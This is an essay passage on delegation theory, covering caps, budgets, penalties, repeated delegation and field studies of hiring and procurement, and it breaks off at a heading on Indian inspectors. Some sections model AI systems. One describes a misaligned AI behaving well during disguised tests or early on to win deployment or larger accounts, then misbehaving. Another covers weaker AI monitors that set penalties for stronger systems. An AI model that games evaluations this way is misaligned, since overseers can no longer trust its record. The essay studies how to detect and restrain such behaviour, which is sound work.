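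Guarding against the worst case can also raise the average loss. For the manager with a $5 million bias, He and colleagues' rule reduces the worst loss from 0.25 to 0.166. But if all states are equally likely, its average loss is 0.146, compared with 0.083 for a fixed budget of $5 million. For a $2 million bias, the average loss is 0.038, compared with 0.029 for the $8 million cap. The least favourable probabilities for the $5 million case put nearly half the weight on the two extreme states and none between $5 million and $10 million. A principal who finds those probabilities implausible has less reason to accept a higher average loss in order to guard against them.

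Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, object that many worst-case rules are fragile as well. Such a rule protects the principal against every distribution in some set, but may perform far worse under distributions just outside it. One of their examples is Guo and Shmaya's (2023) rule for choosing projects. The agent proposes one of the available projects, and the principal wants to limit her regret, the difference between what the best available project would give her and what she gets.

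Suppose every project is worth between 0.5 and 1 to the agent and between 0 and 1 to the principal. The rule accepts any project worth at least two thirds to the principal. It accepts any other project with a probability that gives the agent an expected payoff of 0.5 from proposing it. The principal's regret then never exceeds one third.

Suppose two projects are available. The first is worth 0.5 to the agent and 1 to the principal, and the second is worth 1 to the agent and nothing to the principal. The agent expects 0.5 from proposing either, and by assumption it proposes the first, which the principal prefers. But if the first were worth 0.49 to the agent, the agent would propose the second. The principal would get nothing, and her regret would be 1, the largest possible.

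Ball and Kattwinkel find that such failures often occur when the worst case is drawn from a small set of exact distributions, because the best rule then fits those distributions too closely. They suggest widening the set to include all nearby distributions before choosing the rule. Guarantees that cover every distribution pass their test, since nothing lies outside the set, and so do guarantees that cover every distribution with a given average. This objection therefore doesn't apply to Jia's random cap or the rule from He and colleagues.

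## How should limits work across many decisions?

A limit on the total across decisions makes an agent compare its options, which a separate limit on each decision cannot do. Suppose a manager reviews ten project proposals a year. Each is equally likely to be worth anything from −$1 million to +$1 million to headquarters, and only she can see its value. She prefers good projects to bad ones, but likes running projects so much that she would approve even the worst.

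With a single proposal, headquarters can't use what she knows. If it lets her decide, she always approves, and the project is worth nothing on average. If it forbids approval, it also gets nothing. But if it tells her to approve exactly five of the ten, approving one project means giving up another, so she picks the five best, which are worth about $2.27 million in total on average. Headquarters would make $2.5 million on average if it could see the values and approved every project worth more than nothing.

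With ten proposals, the limit secures 91% of what is possible. If headquarters always permits half of the proposals, the figure is 80% with four proposals and 99% with a hundred. The limit falls short of 100% because the number of worthwhile projects varies from year to year, while headquarters has to fix the number of approvals in advance.

### Rankings, quotas and budgets

Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) showed that limits of this kind can be the best available to a principal who knows little about what the agent wants. The principal in his model knows how likely each state is, but judges a rule by how well it would work with the least favourable agent. He calls a rule aligned delegation if every agent the principal might face would follow it by acting as though they shared the principal's preferences.

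One of his examples is a teacher who grades a class. She and the school agree that better students should get higher grades, but she may want to grade too leniently, too harshly, or with too many As and Fs. The school can fix how many students get each grade and ask her only to rank them. She then has no reason to lie, because swapping two students would give the weaker one the higher grade, which she doesn't want either.

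Letting the teacher vary the number of As gains the school nothing in the worst case. She might care almost entirely about giving high grades and consider merit only to break ties. She would then use all her freedom to raise grades, however the students had performed. The school may as well choose the best number of each grade itself.

A ranking requires the agent to see every case before deciding any. If cases arrive one at a time, Frankel replaces the ranking with a quota, a list of actions from which the agent crosses one off at each decision. Suppose the right investment in each of two projects is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $10 million. The best list is $3.33 million and $6.67 million if the manager sees both projects first, and $3.75 million and $6.25 million if she must decide the first before seeing the second. Compared with investing $5 million in each, the ranking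 gives headquarters a third of the gain from full information, and the quota gives 18.75%.

Headquarters can allow more freedom if it knows that the manager's bias is the same at every level of demand, even if it doesn't know how large the bias is. Her payoff from investing a when the right amount is θ can be written out as

−(a − θ − b)² = −(a − θ)² + 2ba − 2bθ − b².

Nothing she does affects the last two terms, so her bias influences her only through 2ba, which depends on how much she invests. If headquarters fixes total investment, the sum of the 2ba terms across projects is fixed too, and she divides the money exactly as headquarters would. With $10 million for two projects that ought to get $8 million and $4 million, she invests $7 million and $3 million.

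The table compares the average loss per decision when demand for each project is independent. The caps are for a known bias of $2 million, while the other columns hold whatever the bias is. (The budget figures assume that she can move money between projects without restriction.)

| Number of decisions | Separate $8 million caps | Ranking | Budget, all projects seen first | Budget, one project at a time |
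|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

If each decision has its own cap, the loss per decision stays the same however many decisions there are. A single budget covering all the decisions becomes more accurate as their number grows, because the average of many independent demands is easier to predict.

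If demand for the projects rises and falls together, much of this advantage disappears. With many projects, the loss under a fixed budget approaches ρ/12, where ρ is the correlation between demand for any two projects. Once ρ exceeds about 0.35, headquarters does better with the separate caps.

### Preferences that defeat a limit on the total

A ranking works as long as both parties want higher actions in higher states, but that condition is not enough for a quota to work. In an example from Frankel, the agent must take each of two actions once and sees the first case before the second. Suppose the manager must fund exactly one of two projects, each equally likely to be weak, middling or strong. Both parties want to fund strong projects and reject weak ones, but headquarters would rather reject a middling project and the manager would rather fund it.

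If the manager saw both projects together, she and headquarters would agree to fund the stronger. But if she sees them one at a time and the first is middling, headquarters wants to wait, because it expects an unknown project to be better on average. The manager considers the unknown project worse, so she funds the first. Quadratic payoffs prevent this disagreement, because both parties then judge an unknown project by its expected state.

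Budgets fail with agents who are drawn to moderate or extreme actions. A teacher who must keep the class average at a B can give everyone a B. Similarly, the cautious manager described earlier adjusts investment only a quarter as much as headquarters would like. With a budget for ten projects, the loss is about 0.051, slightly worse than the 0.047 under full discretion. A ranking reduces it to 0.015, because the investment she prefers still rises with demand. Headquarters can also fix the variance of her investments as well as their total, which restores alignment whenever the agent's ideal action is linear in the state.

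These results also assume that the agent has the same bias in every decision. Suppose the manager oversees equal numbers of factories and acquisitions, and wants to spend $2 million too much on each factory and $4 million too much on each acquisition. A budget removes only the average bias of $3 million, so she still moves $1 million from each factory to an acquisition. Limits on each category can help. Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, found that the best limits may restrict even a category on which the two parties agree, because this reduces how much their disagreement elsewhere affects the whole allocation.

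Limiting how many times an agent may take an action cannot align an agent that wants the opposite of what the principal wants. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, for example, an AI system with opposed preferences uses its treatment quota on patients whom treatment would harm.

### When the principal knows the bias

A principal who knows that the agent wants too much can let it spend less than the full budget. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) extends the idea of a cap to several decisions. If the agent's biases are constant, the best limit may be a ceiling on a weighted average of its actions.

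For a manager with two projects and a bias of $2 million on each, the best ceiling on the total is about $12.4 million. The loss per project is then 0.026, compared with 0.029 under separate caps and 0.042 under a fixed budget. The manager already divides the money correctly, so headquarters only has to limit the average. It can choose the ceiling as it would choose a cap for a single project, using average demand in place of that project's demand. Very high averages are rare, so the ceiling can be tighter, at $6.2 million per project instead of $8 million.

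The weights adjust for biases that differ between decisions. If the manager's bias is $2 million for factories and $4 million for acquisitions, the term 2ba is twice as large for each dollar spent on acquisitions. Headquarters can offset this by counting each acquisition dollar twice towards the limit, but it has to know the ratio of the biases.

More generally, Frankel finds that caps give the principal close to its ideal payoff when there are many independent decisions.

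### Spending permission over time

An agent that loses any budget left unspent at the end of the year has a reason to waste it. Siemroth (2022), in *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending*, studies this in a two-period model where the agent knows how much the organisation needs to spend and can misuse the rest. The best rules let the agent carry over a share of the unused money and specify which levels of spending the principal will audit.

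All these limits require the principal to keep its word, and repeated dealings can give it a reason to. In Alonso and Matouschek's model of relational delegation, headquarters deals with a new manager each period, and everyone learns afterwards what the right investment was. Under an $8 million cap, headquarters could cut any request below the cap by $2 million and avoid a loss of 0.04. But later managers would stop trusting it, and its loss would rise from 0.029 to 0.061, the loss it can expect when managers only advise. Headquarters respects the cap if it values the next period at least 56% as much as the present one. If the manager's bias is $1 million, 31% is enough.

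In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) consider a headquarters that deals with the same manager over many periods. Each period, headquarters either freezes investment or lets her decide whether to adopt a project that may be good or bad. She wants to adopt every project, while headquarters wants only the good ones. It cannot pay her to reject a bad project, but it can reward her for doing so by letting her adopt bad ones later.

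Permission then works like an account that shrinks with each project and grows when she holds back. Suppose she values a project next year at 90% of the same project today. To give up a bad project worth $1 million to her now, she needs extra permission worth at least $1.11 million next year, so her savings must earn interest. But the account cannot grow without limit, because headquarters provides that interest by accepting bad projects. She knows that if it owed her too many, it would do better to freeze investment for good.

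In Lipnowski and Ramos's best equilibria, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time, and the firm ends up investing less but at a higher return. In models where the principal can commit, the agent's rewards usually come late. A principal whose promises are less reliable has to give the agent freedom sooner.

### When should good behaviour earn more discretion?

In the account model, headquarters rewards the manager's restraint with discretion, but learns nothing new from it about the manager's preferences, which it already knows. An agent can also earn discretion through results, because they are evidence. Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studies an agent running a project that produces successes at either a high or a low rate. The agent starts with private information about which rate is more likely. It also values successes more than the principal does, so it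 would continue the project for longer than the principal wants.

The best rule is to stop a project when the principal's odds that it is good fall to a cutoff, which the principal can apply as a sliding deadline. Suppose a good project succeeds twice a year on average and a poor one once. The principal starts from even odds and sets the cutoff at one to two. About eight months without a success halves the odds, so the first deadline is about eight months away. Each success doubles the odds and extends the deadline by another eight months.

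Pessimistic agents choose to stop before the deadline, though later than the principal would like. The deadline forces the most optimistic agents to stop too soon. The principal never wants to revise the rule partway through.

An agent may also know in advance how good its information will be. In *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (2016), Daniel Krähmer and Eugen Kováč let such an agent choose one of several delegation sets before the information arrives, and an action from that set afterward. An agent that expects to learn a lot has more use for extreme options than one that expects to learn little, so its choice of set can reveal how much freedom it would use well.

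Good conduct is weaker evidence of an agent's motives when the agent knows what it will gain by behaving well. Suppose an AI purchasing system could gain $1,000 by misusing a small account, but will get control of a $1 million account if it behaves well. A misaligned system that cares enough about the larger account will behave as an aligned one would, so the company can't tell from a clean record which kind it has. Frankel mentions earlier models, by Joel Sobel and others, in which a biased agent adjusts its early reports so that it will be trusted later. A record therefore justifies more discretion only if a badly motivated agent would have been unlikely to produce it, either because it couldn't fake the results or because it had as much to gain from misbehaving then as it would have later.

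### Tests before deployment

Chen and colleagues study disguised tests, which make a clean record more informative. In their model, an AI system takes N tests that look exactly like the real task, and it remembers none of them. Its probability of behaving well, p, is therefore the same in every test and in deployment.

Suppose the principal deploys the system only if it behaves well in every test. A misaligned system gains R if it misbehaves once deployed, loses 1 if it behaves well, and gets nothing if it is never deployed. Its expected payoff is

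pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p].

If p is zero, the system never gets through the tests. If p is one, it always gets through, but then has to do a task it dislikes. Its best choice lies in between, at

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

An aligned system passes every time. The table shows how a misaligned one fares when R is 1.

| Number of tests | Chance of behaving well in each task | Chance of passing every test |
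|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% |

More tests make the system more careful, but never careful enough to offset the extra chances of catching it. A system with more to gain takes longer to catch. If R is 9, it passes ten tests 13% of the time and fifty tests 0.2% of the time.

The principal may even prefer to deploy such a system. When R is 9, the system will behave well up to 90% of the time in return for deployment, which benefits the principal if good behaviour helps it as much as bad behaviour harms it. The principal can require good behaviour in just under 90% of a large number of tests and deploy any system that meets the standard. This works only if the principal can commit to the rule. Chen and colleagues show that without commitment, the principal can never do better than by deploying only aligned systems.

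Hiding the number of tests is a weaker substitute for erasing the system's memory. A system that remembers its past tasks might still not know whether the next one is real, because the principal could stop testing at any point. This works only if the principal sometimes deploys a system after few tests or none. A principal who cannot commit to doing this will refuse unless it already trusts the system, and Chen and colleagues prove that the tests are then useless.

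Chen and colleagues find that tests don't have to be perfectly disguised as deployment if the principal can commit and run many of them, as long as every clue the system might see in deployment also appears regularly in testing. If only one test in a hundred looks real, a system can behave perfectly in the other 99, so the principal needs about a hundred times as many tests to catch it. No number of tests will be enough if none of them ever looks real.

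### An agent that takes thousands of small actions

Suppose an AI system buys computing capacity 1,000 times a month. The right amount to spend on each purchase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the system always tries to spend $20 more than that. With full discretion, it overspends by $20,000 a month. The best cap on single purchases, $80, still lets it overspend by an average of $12,000 a month, even though no single purchase looks unusual.

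A monthly budget of $50,000 removes the bias, and the company doesn't need to know how large the bias is. The system can't foresee its later needs, so it will sometimes save too much or too little for them, but its typical error is about $2.50 per purchase, compared with $17 under the cap.

But the budget alone would also permit a single purchase of $50,000. A system with the assumed preferences would never make one, but the company may be wrong about its preferences. Adding a limit of, say, $150 on each purchase has almost no downside, because a system that spreads its budget sensibly will rarely reach it.

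Having many actions does not protect the company against an error that affects them all. If a busy month raises the need for each of 1,000 actions by $10, the budget is $10,000 too small. The system's request for more money is poor evidence of a shortfall, since a biased system would make the same request in a quiet month. The company can instead tie the budget to something it observes for itself, such as the number of customers served.

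A budget also restrains only the actions that count against it. A dollar limit gives a system a reason to compare one purchase with another, but no reason to delete fewer files, send customers fewer messages or limit anything else that doesn't spend money.

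## Should high-impact actions be forbidden or penalised?

Headquarters can charge the manager for every dollar she invests instead of capping her investment. If it knows her bias exactly, the charge works better than any cap. If it doesn't, a cap may be better, especially when the bias is rare and large.

### A known bias

A penalty of t for each unit of investment lowers the manager's choice by t/2, so a penalty of 2b cancels her bias and reduces the loss to zero. The best cap leaves a loss of b² − (4/3)b³, which is 0.029 when her bias is $2 million. To cancel that bias, the penalty on each extra $1 million of investment has to equal her loss from missing her ideal by $2 million.

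Headquarters also doesn't need to estimate demand to set this penalty. The best cap depends on how common the high states are, but a penalty of 2b produces the right investment in every state. It even works on a manager whose bias is above $5 million, for whom no cap was worth setting when all states were equally likely.

### An uncertain bias

If headquarters doesn't know the bias, it can cancel only part of it. The best single rate is twice the average bias, and the remaining loss equals the variance of the bias. Offering a choice of rates, with a bonus for accepting a higher one, doesn't help, because a more biased manager expects to invest more and so loses more from a high rate.

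The table compares two cases calculated from the standard model. In the steady case, the manager's bias is equally likely to be $1 million or $3 million. In the rare case, there is a 95% chance that she is unbiased and a 5% chance that she wants $7 million too much.

| | Loss, steady case | Loss, rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.0500 | 0.0245 |
| Best cap | 0.0332 | 0.0105 |
| Best penalty at a single rate | 0.0100 | 0.0233 |
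| Best cap and single rate together | 0.0092 | 0.0105 |
| Best penalty schedule of any shape | 0.0081 | 0.0103 |

In the steady case, the penalty cancels the average bias of $2 million, so the manager ends up $1 million too low or too high. The best cap, $7.8 million, leaves more than three times as large a loss as the penalty does.

In the rare case, the average bias is only $350,000. A penalty that offsets this average makes the unbiased manager underspend by $350,000, while the biased one still overspends by $6.65 million at every level of demand. The best cap, $8.4 million, does about as much harm as the penalty when the manager is unbiased, but it reduces the biased manager's contribution to the expected loss from 0.022 under the penalty to 0.009.

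Penalties therefore suit a bias that is known and steady, and caps suit one that is rare and large. With m for the average bias and s² for its variance, the penalty does better when

m² > (2/3)[(m² + s²)^(3/2) + average of b³].

This holds as long as no possible bias exceeds the best cap. If the manager is either unbiased or wants $2 million too much, the penalty does better when the chance of bias is above about 19%. If the possible bias is $4 million instead, the chance has to be above about 44%.

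Using both a cap and a penalty is never worse than using the better one alone, because headquarters can always set the penalty to zero or the cap too high to bind. But it has to choose them together. In the rare case, if headquarters keeps the penalty that would be best on its own and adds the best cap to go with it, the loss is 0.0111, which is higher than with the cap alone. The best penalty to combine with a cap is less than a fifth as large, and adding it improves the result by less than 1%.

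In the last row of the table, the rate can vary with the amount invested. In the rare case, the best schedule charges little or nothing up to $8.4 million. Above that, it charges the full rate needed to cancel a $7 million bias. An unbiased manager never pays the higher rate, and a biased one pays it only when the right investment is above $8.4 million. This schedule works almost like the cap and does only slightly better.

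### Prices and quantities

Regulators face a similar choice when deciding whether to tax pollution or fix how much each plant may emit. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), considers a planner who wants a producer to supply something, such as clean air, but doesn't know exactly what it will cost. The planner can order a quantity, or set a price and let the producer decide how much to supply. The order specifies an exact amount, so it resembles a fixed budget more than a cap.

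With full information, the two methods give the same result. If the planner's error about marginal cost has variance σ², the advantage of the price is approximately

Δ = (σ²/2C″²)(C″ + B″).

C″ is how fast marginal cost rises with output, and B″, which is negative, is how fast marginal benefit changes. Under a price, the producer supplies less when costs turn out to be high, which saves money but makes supply unpredictable. The price is better if marginal cost changes faster than marginal benefit, and the order is better if it changes more slowly. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, reports that the same rule applies to each of several jurisdictions that affect one another, provided their uncertainties are independent.

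Fixing a quantity is better than setting a price when missing the target slightly does great harm. Weitzman mentions the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for flights would get them from the cheapest suppliers, but might not get enough of them. By the same reasoning, a penalty is a poor way to control an AI system's impact if the harm rises sharply beyond some point, unless the penalty rises just as sharply there.

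Weitzman also notes that prices can go disastrously wrong in more circumstances than quantities can, so planners who are unsure how costs and benefits behave may prefer quantities. The rare case above is similar, because a single penalty rate barely restrains a very biased manager.

Prices do better when there are many producers with independent costs, because high-cost producers cut back while low-cost ones expand, so total output varies less. Suppose marginal benefit changes three times as fast as marginal cost. With one producer, the planner should order a quantity. With ten similar producers whose costs are independent, the planner should set a price instead. If the correlation between their costs is one half, the planner should go back to ordering quantities.

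Weitzman compares setting prices with setting quantities because both methods are simple and familiar. He doesn't claim that either is ideal, and he mentions a two-tiered price as one alternative. He also observes that firms almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices. Ford and General Motors tried it on a limited scale and gave it up. Holmström's proposal to charge factories for their borrowing similarly failed at Ahlstrom.

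### Why delegation theory seldom uses penalties

A firm can rarely fine its managers, but it can make large requests unpleasant. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) gives the example of a manager who must fill out more forms, or get approval from more offices, to receive a bigger budget. Universities ask for a proposal of a few pages even for small grants that nearly every applicant receives, which discourages people who would hardly benefit. Economists call such burdens money burning, because the agent loses something that nobody else receives.

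The principal pays for the waste through the manager's salary. In Ambrus and Egorov's model, headquarters offers the lowest salary at which she will take the job, and that salary has to compensate her for the paperwork she expects and for the investments she would like to make but can't.

Whether paperwork is worthwhile depends on how much more an error matters to headquarters than to the manager. Call this ratio A. When all states are equally likely and her bias is $2 million, Ambrus and Egorov's solution gives the following results:

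- If A is 1, the best contract has no paperwork and a cap of $10 million. The cap is looser than the usual $8 million because headquarters now has to compensate the manager for restricting her.
- If A is 2, she may invest up to $8 million freely, and the paperwork then increases with the amount. When the right investment is $8 million, she chooses $9 million instead of the $10 million she wants. Compared with the best cap, this reduces headquarters' total cost by less than 2%.
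- If A is 10, paperwork applies to nearly all investments. When the right amount is $5 million, she chooses $5.5 million. The total cost is 46% lower than under the best cap.

For any A up to 1, a cap is enough. Paperwork becomes valuable when decisions matter far more to the organisation than to the person making them, as they might for a government official with a small private stake in a large project. If headquarters can pay bonuses but can't impose fines, the best contract may combine bonuses for modest requests with paperwork for large ones.

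Amador and Bagwell give another reason for counting the waste as a loss to both sides. Governments negotiating a trade agreement may want to maximise their combined welfare, so a wasteful procedure that burdens one of them counts against the whole agreement. In their general model, allowing money burning tightens the conditions for a simple interval only when the principal's payoff curves more sharply than the agent's. This matches the role of A in the example. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for money burning to be part of the best contract.

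### When the reward is only a number

In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, an AI system needs no salary to make up for a lower reward, so a developer can penalise it during training without paying it more. The usual reason for leaving penalties out of delegation theory therefore doesn't apply to training.

A burden placed on the agent still burdens the principal if it uses up real resources. A company might require an AI agent to write a justification for each large purchase and wait for a person to read it. This uses computing time and the reviewer's time, and delays the purchase, whether or not the agent minds.

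A penalty that costs nothing also has to be the right size, which depends on how strongly the agent cares about its own goal. If it cares k times as much as the developer assumed, a penalty of t lowers its choice by t/(2k) instead of t/2. Suppose an AI system has a bias of $2 million and the developer sets the penalty at 2b:

- If the system cares half as much as expected, it underspends by $2 million, and the loss is 0.040, the same as with full discretion.
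- If it cares twice as much as expected, it still overspends by $1 million, and the loss is 0.010.

An $8 million cap has the same effect in both cases. If the two cases are equally likely, the developer should reduce the penalty to about 59% of 2b. The loss is then 0.011, still well below the 0.029 under the cap. Weitzman likewise found that uncertainty about how producers respond to a price strengthens the case for setting a quantity instead. The size of the uncertainty matters, as it does for the bias itself.

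### What a reward can respond to

A penalty can depend only on what the person setting it can measure. Bergemann and colleagues classify rewards by how precisely an evaluator can measure the agent's action and the state. The table gives examples for an AI system that buys computing capacity, where the state is the amount the company needs.

| | No measure of the state | Rough measure of the state | Exact measure of the state |
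|---|---|---|---|
| **No measure of the action** | No useful reward | Reward for forecasts that fit the rough measure | Reward for accurate forecasts of need |
| **Rough measure of the action** | Fee for spending above a threshold | Threshold fee that is lower in busy periods | Threshold fee that depends on the exact need |
| **Exact measure of the action** | Cap, or penalty per dollar | Cap or penalty that is looser in busy periods | Penalty for any departure from the right amount |

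The caps and per-unit penalties discussed so far belong in the bottom left cell. In the bottom right cell, the company can get the right action in every state, whatever the system's bias. Rewarding forecasts can reveal the system's information about the state, but not its preferences or capabilities.

Even rough information about the right amount can improve a cap. Suppose the system's bias is $2 million and the company can see for itself whether the right amount is above or below $5 million. It can then set a cap of $8 million if the amount is above and $3 million if it is below, which reduces the loss from 0.029 to 0.019.

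A penalty based on a rough measure of the action can also do as well as the best cap. Suppose the company sees only whether the system spent more than $5 million, and charges a single fee if it did. The fee lowers the system's payoff by as much as missing its ideal by $4 million would. The system then spends exactly $5 million whenever the right amount is between $3 million and $7 million, and otherwise spends $2 million too much. The loss is 0.029, the same as under an $8 million cap. Replacing the $5 million threshold with two thresholds, at $3 million and $7 million, each with the same fee, lowers the loss to 0.019.

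But a rough measure can miss the differences that matter most. A penalty per deleted file is the same for a temporary file as for the only copy of a customer database. The company could make the penalty high enough to protect the database, but then the system wouldn't delete temporary files either. Forbidding the system to delete the database would avoid this problem, provided the company knows in advance what to protect.

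### Letting another AI system set the penalty

Someone still has to estimate the bias that a penalty is meant to cancel. Bergemann and colleagues consider leaving this estimate to a weaker AI monitor, which can't do the task itself but can detect the stronger system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The monitor may be biased too, and if it can choose any penalty, it will make the stronger system do exactly what the monitor wants.

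Suppose the monitor wants to spend $1 million too much, while the stronger system is either unbiased or wants $3 million too much. With control over penalties, the monitor produces a loss of 0.010 in both cases. The user can instead let it choose only a set of permitted actions, or only whether to give the system full discretion or impose a $5 million budget. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to be biased:

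| Chance that the stronger system is biased | Power the user should give the monitor |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Choose between full discretion and a fixed budget |
| 9% to 12% | Choose the permitted actions |
| Above 12% | Choose the penalty |

If the stronger system is probably unbiased, giving the monitor more power is likely to make that system worse. The more biased the monitor is, the less control over the stronger system the user should generally give it.

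Bergemann and colleagues also design a menu of penalties that leads even a biased monitor to cancel the stronger system's bias exactly. Each penalty on the menu comes with rewards for two extreme actions, one far too high and one far too low. If the monitor chooses a penalty that is too weak or too strong, the stronger system will take one of these actions in some states. The monitor dislikes these extreme actions enough to choose the right penalty.

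The user needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias, but the monitor has to measure the stronger system's bias without error. If the monitor's bias is at most $1 million, the high extreme must be about $15.6 million, well above anything the user would want. If an honest monitor underestimated the stronger system's bias by just $100,000, the stronger system would spend about $15.6 million in 1% of states. The loss would be about 0.003, more than 30 times the loss from the same mistake with an ordinary penalty.

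## What has happened when organisations restricted discretion?

Field evidence on whether restricting people's discretion helps is mixed. Managers who often overrode a job test hired people who left sooner. But government buyers in Pakistan paid lower prices once their auditors had less power over them, and a pollution regulator in India chose which factories to inspect much better than a lottery did. The results differ partly because something different replaced the agent's judgement in each case.

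### Managers who overrode a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Among workers who had left, the median stay was 99 days, and new recruits usually spent their first weeks in paid training. The firms therefore badly wanted people who would stay.

The firms introduced an online test at different times in different places. It rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but were free to ignore them. After a location adopted the test, its new workers stayed about 25% longer.

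Hoffman and colleagues then looked at how often managers overrode the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating, and divided the total by the maximum possible with the same applicants and vacancies. The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time than those hired by other managers at the same location with similar applicants.

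The test also helped less where exceptions were common. The estimates imply that it lengthened stays by about 45% at locations one standard deviation below the average exception rate, and by 9% at locations one standard deviation above it.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken. More exceptions did not mean better hires, as they should have if managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Managers sometimes hired a red applicant ahead of a green one whom the firm hired in a later month. These green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones. When managers preferred a yellow applicant to a green one, the difference was only 4%, and the estimate was imprecise.

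Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions had accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. These managers' hires did not appear more productive in figures on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned discretion at random. The records also list hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test. The result holds when there were at least as many green applicants as vacancies, which makes this explanation less likely. All the managers in the study were free to make exceptions, so it doesn't measure what would happen if a firm banned exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs.

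### Which overrides show knowledge and which show bias

A manager may hire many low scorers because she is good at spotting talent or because she hires people she likes. In *Selecting Applicants*, Frankel (2021) works out how a firm should limit such a manager's discretion. In his model, the firm hires a fixed share of a large pool of applicants and sees all their test scores. The manager also forms a private impression of each applicant's quality, and has likes and dislikes unrelated to the job.

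The firm can tell whether a manager is acting on knowledge or bias by looking at her marginal hires, the people she was only just willing to take. An unbiased manager judges everyone by expected quality, so her marginal hires are equally good on average whatever their scores. A biased manager's marginal hires are worse at low scores than at high ones, because a low scorer needs more in his favour to be hired, and part of that is her liking for him. Frankel takes this test from research on discrimination that began with Gary Becker in 1957. Hoffman and colleagues mostly compare average hires, which is less direct evidence about individual exceptions, though their comparison with passed-over applicants comes closer.

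In one of Frankel's numerical examples, the firm hires a third of its applicants. The test is a rough guide to quality, the manager's impression is a better one, and her likes and dislikes vary as much as quality does. If scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, Frankel's formulas give these results (quality is in standard deviations above the average applicant):

| Rule | Average score of hires | Average quality of hires |
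|---|---|---|
| Hire strictly by score | 60.9 | 0.49 |
| Manager hires whomever she wants | 53.9 | 0.49 |
| Manager chooses, but her hires must average at least 59 | 59.0 | 0.59 |

Full discretion and no discretion are almost equally good here, and a floor on the average score improves on both by about a fifth. The manager can still hire a promising low scorer, but must also hire high scorers to keep the average up. With full discretion, her marginal hires with a score of 40 would be about 0.66 standard deviations worse than those with a score of 60, while under the best floor the two groups would be equally good.

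The floor should be higher for a manager who is more biased or less well informed. If the firm knows how well informed she is but not how biased, it should fix the average score in advance, because a more biased manager would use any flexibility to hire more low scorers. Flexibility can help when the firm is unsure how well informed she is. It can then set a lower floor, which poorly informed managers will choose to exceed.

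The firm can also work out a manager's knowledge and bias from the average test score of her past hires and their average performance, if she had full discretion when she hired them and did not expect the firm to use her choices against her. Of two managers whose hires performed equally well, the one who hired lower scorers should get more freedom, because she achieved the same quality with less help from the test. A high rate of overrides therefore does not by itself justify a tighter limit.

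A manager might hire differently if she knew how the firm would use her record. Frankel suggests the firm could instead pool the records of many managers, or try different floors and keep the one that produces the best hires.

### Buyers and auditors in Pakistan

Each government office in the Pakistani province of Punjab has a procurement officer who buys supplies such as paper and cleaning products. An auditor from a separate agency has to approve the paperwork before the supplier is paid, and can delay payment by demanding more documents. In a survey, officers said that incomplete paperwork would harm their careers more than overpaying would.

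In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) randomly divided the officers into four groups. Nearly 600 offices took part.

- One group got more autonomy. These officers could spend about $1,000 in cash without prior approval, and for other purchases the auditor could demand only the documents on a fixed list.
- Another group could win bonuses, worth between half a month's and two months' salary, for getting good value.
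- A third group got both.
- The last group got neither.

Autonomy lowered the prices officers paid by about 9%, and they bought the same kinds of goods as before. Prices were about 3% lower with bonuses alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

The effects of autonomy and bonuses both depended on the auditor. Offices in Punjab lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the financial year, so an auditor who is slow or wants a bribe can keep an officer waiting until the last weeks. Bandiera and colleagues therefore used the share of purchases approved in the final month as a sign of a bad auditor. Where this share was low, autonomy made no difference and bonuses cut prices by about 6%. Where it was high, autonomy cut prices by up to 20% and bonuses made no difference.

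This comparison is weaker evidence than the 9% average because Bandiera and colleagues had not planned it before the experiment. It also can't distinguish corrupt auditors from slow ones. Slow auditors can raise prices even if they are honest, because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for their money.

Bandiera and colleagues explain the results with a model in which the officer and the auditor may each be aligned with the public interest or misaligned. In their numerical illustration, the lowest possible price is 100:

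| | No auditor | Aligned auditor | Misaligned auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aligned officer** | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| **Misaligned officer** | 123 | 113 | 138 |

An aligned auditor restrains a misaligned officer, but a misaligned auditor raises the price even when the officer is aligned. If half the officers are misaligned, the average price without auditors is 111.5, and adding auditors lowers it only if fewer than one in six auditors are misaligned. Even if every officer is misaligned, adding auditors lowers the average price only if fewer than 40% of the auditors are misaligned. Auditors who are no better than the officers raise the price, because both may take a share.

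The experiment did not test full discretion. The cash fund had a ceiling, and officers still faced an audit after the end of the year. The list of documents restricted the auditor's discretion rather than the officers'. Officers also had autonomy for only one year, and they already had their jobs when it began. VoxDev's *Autonomy* mentions that greater autonomy might attract dishonest people to the job over time, though it might also improve the quality of the auditors.

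### Inspectors in India

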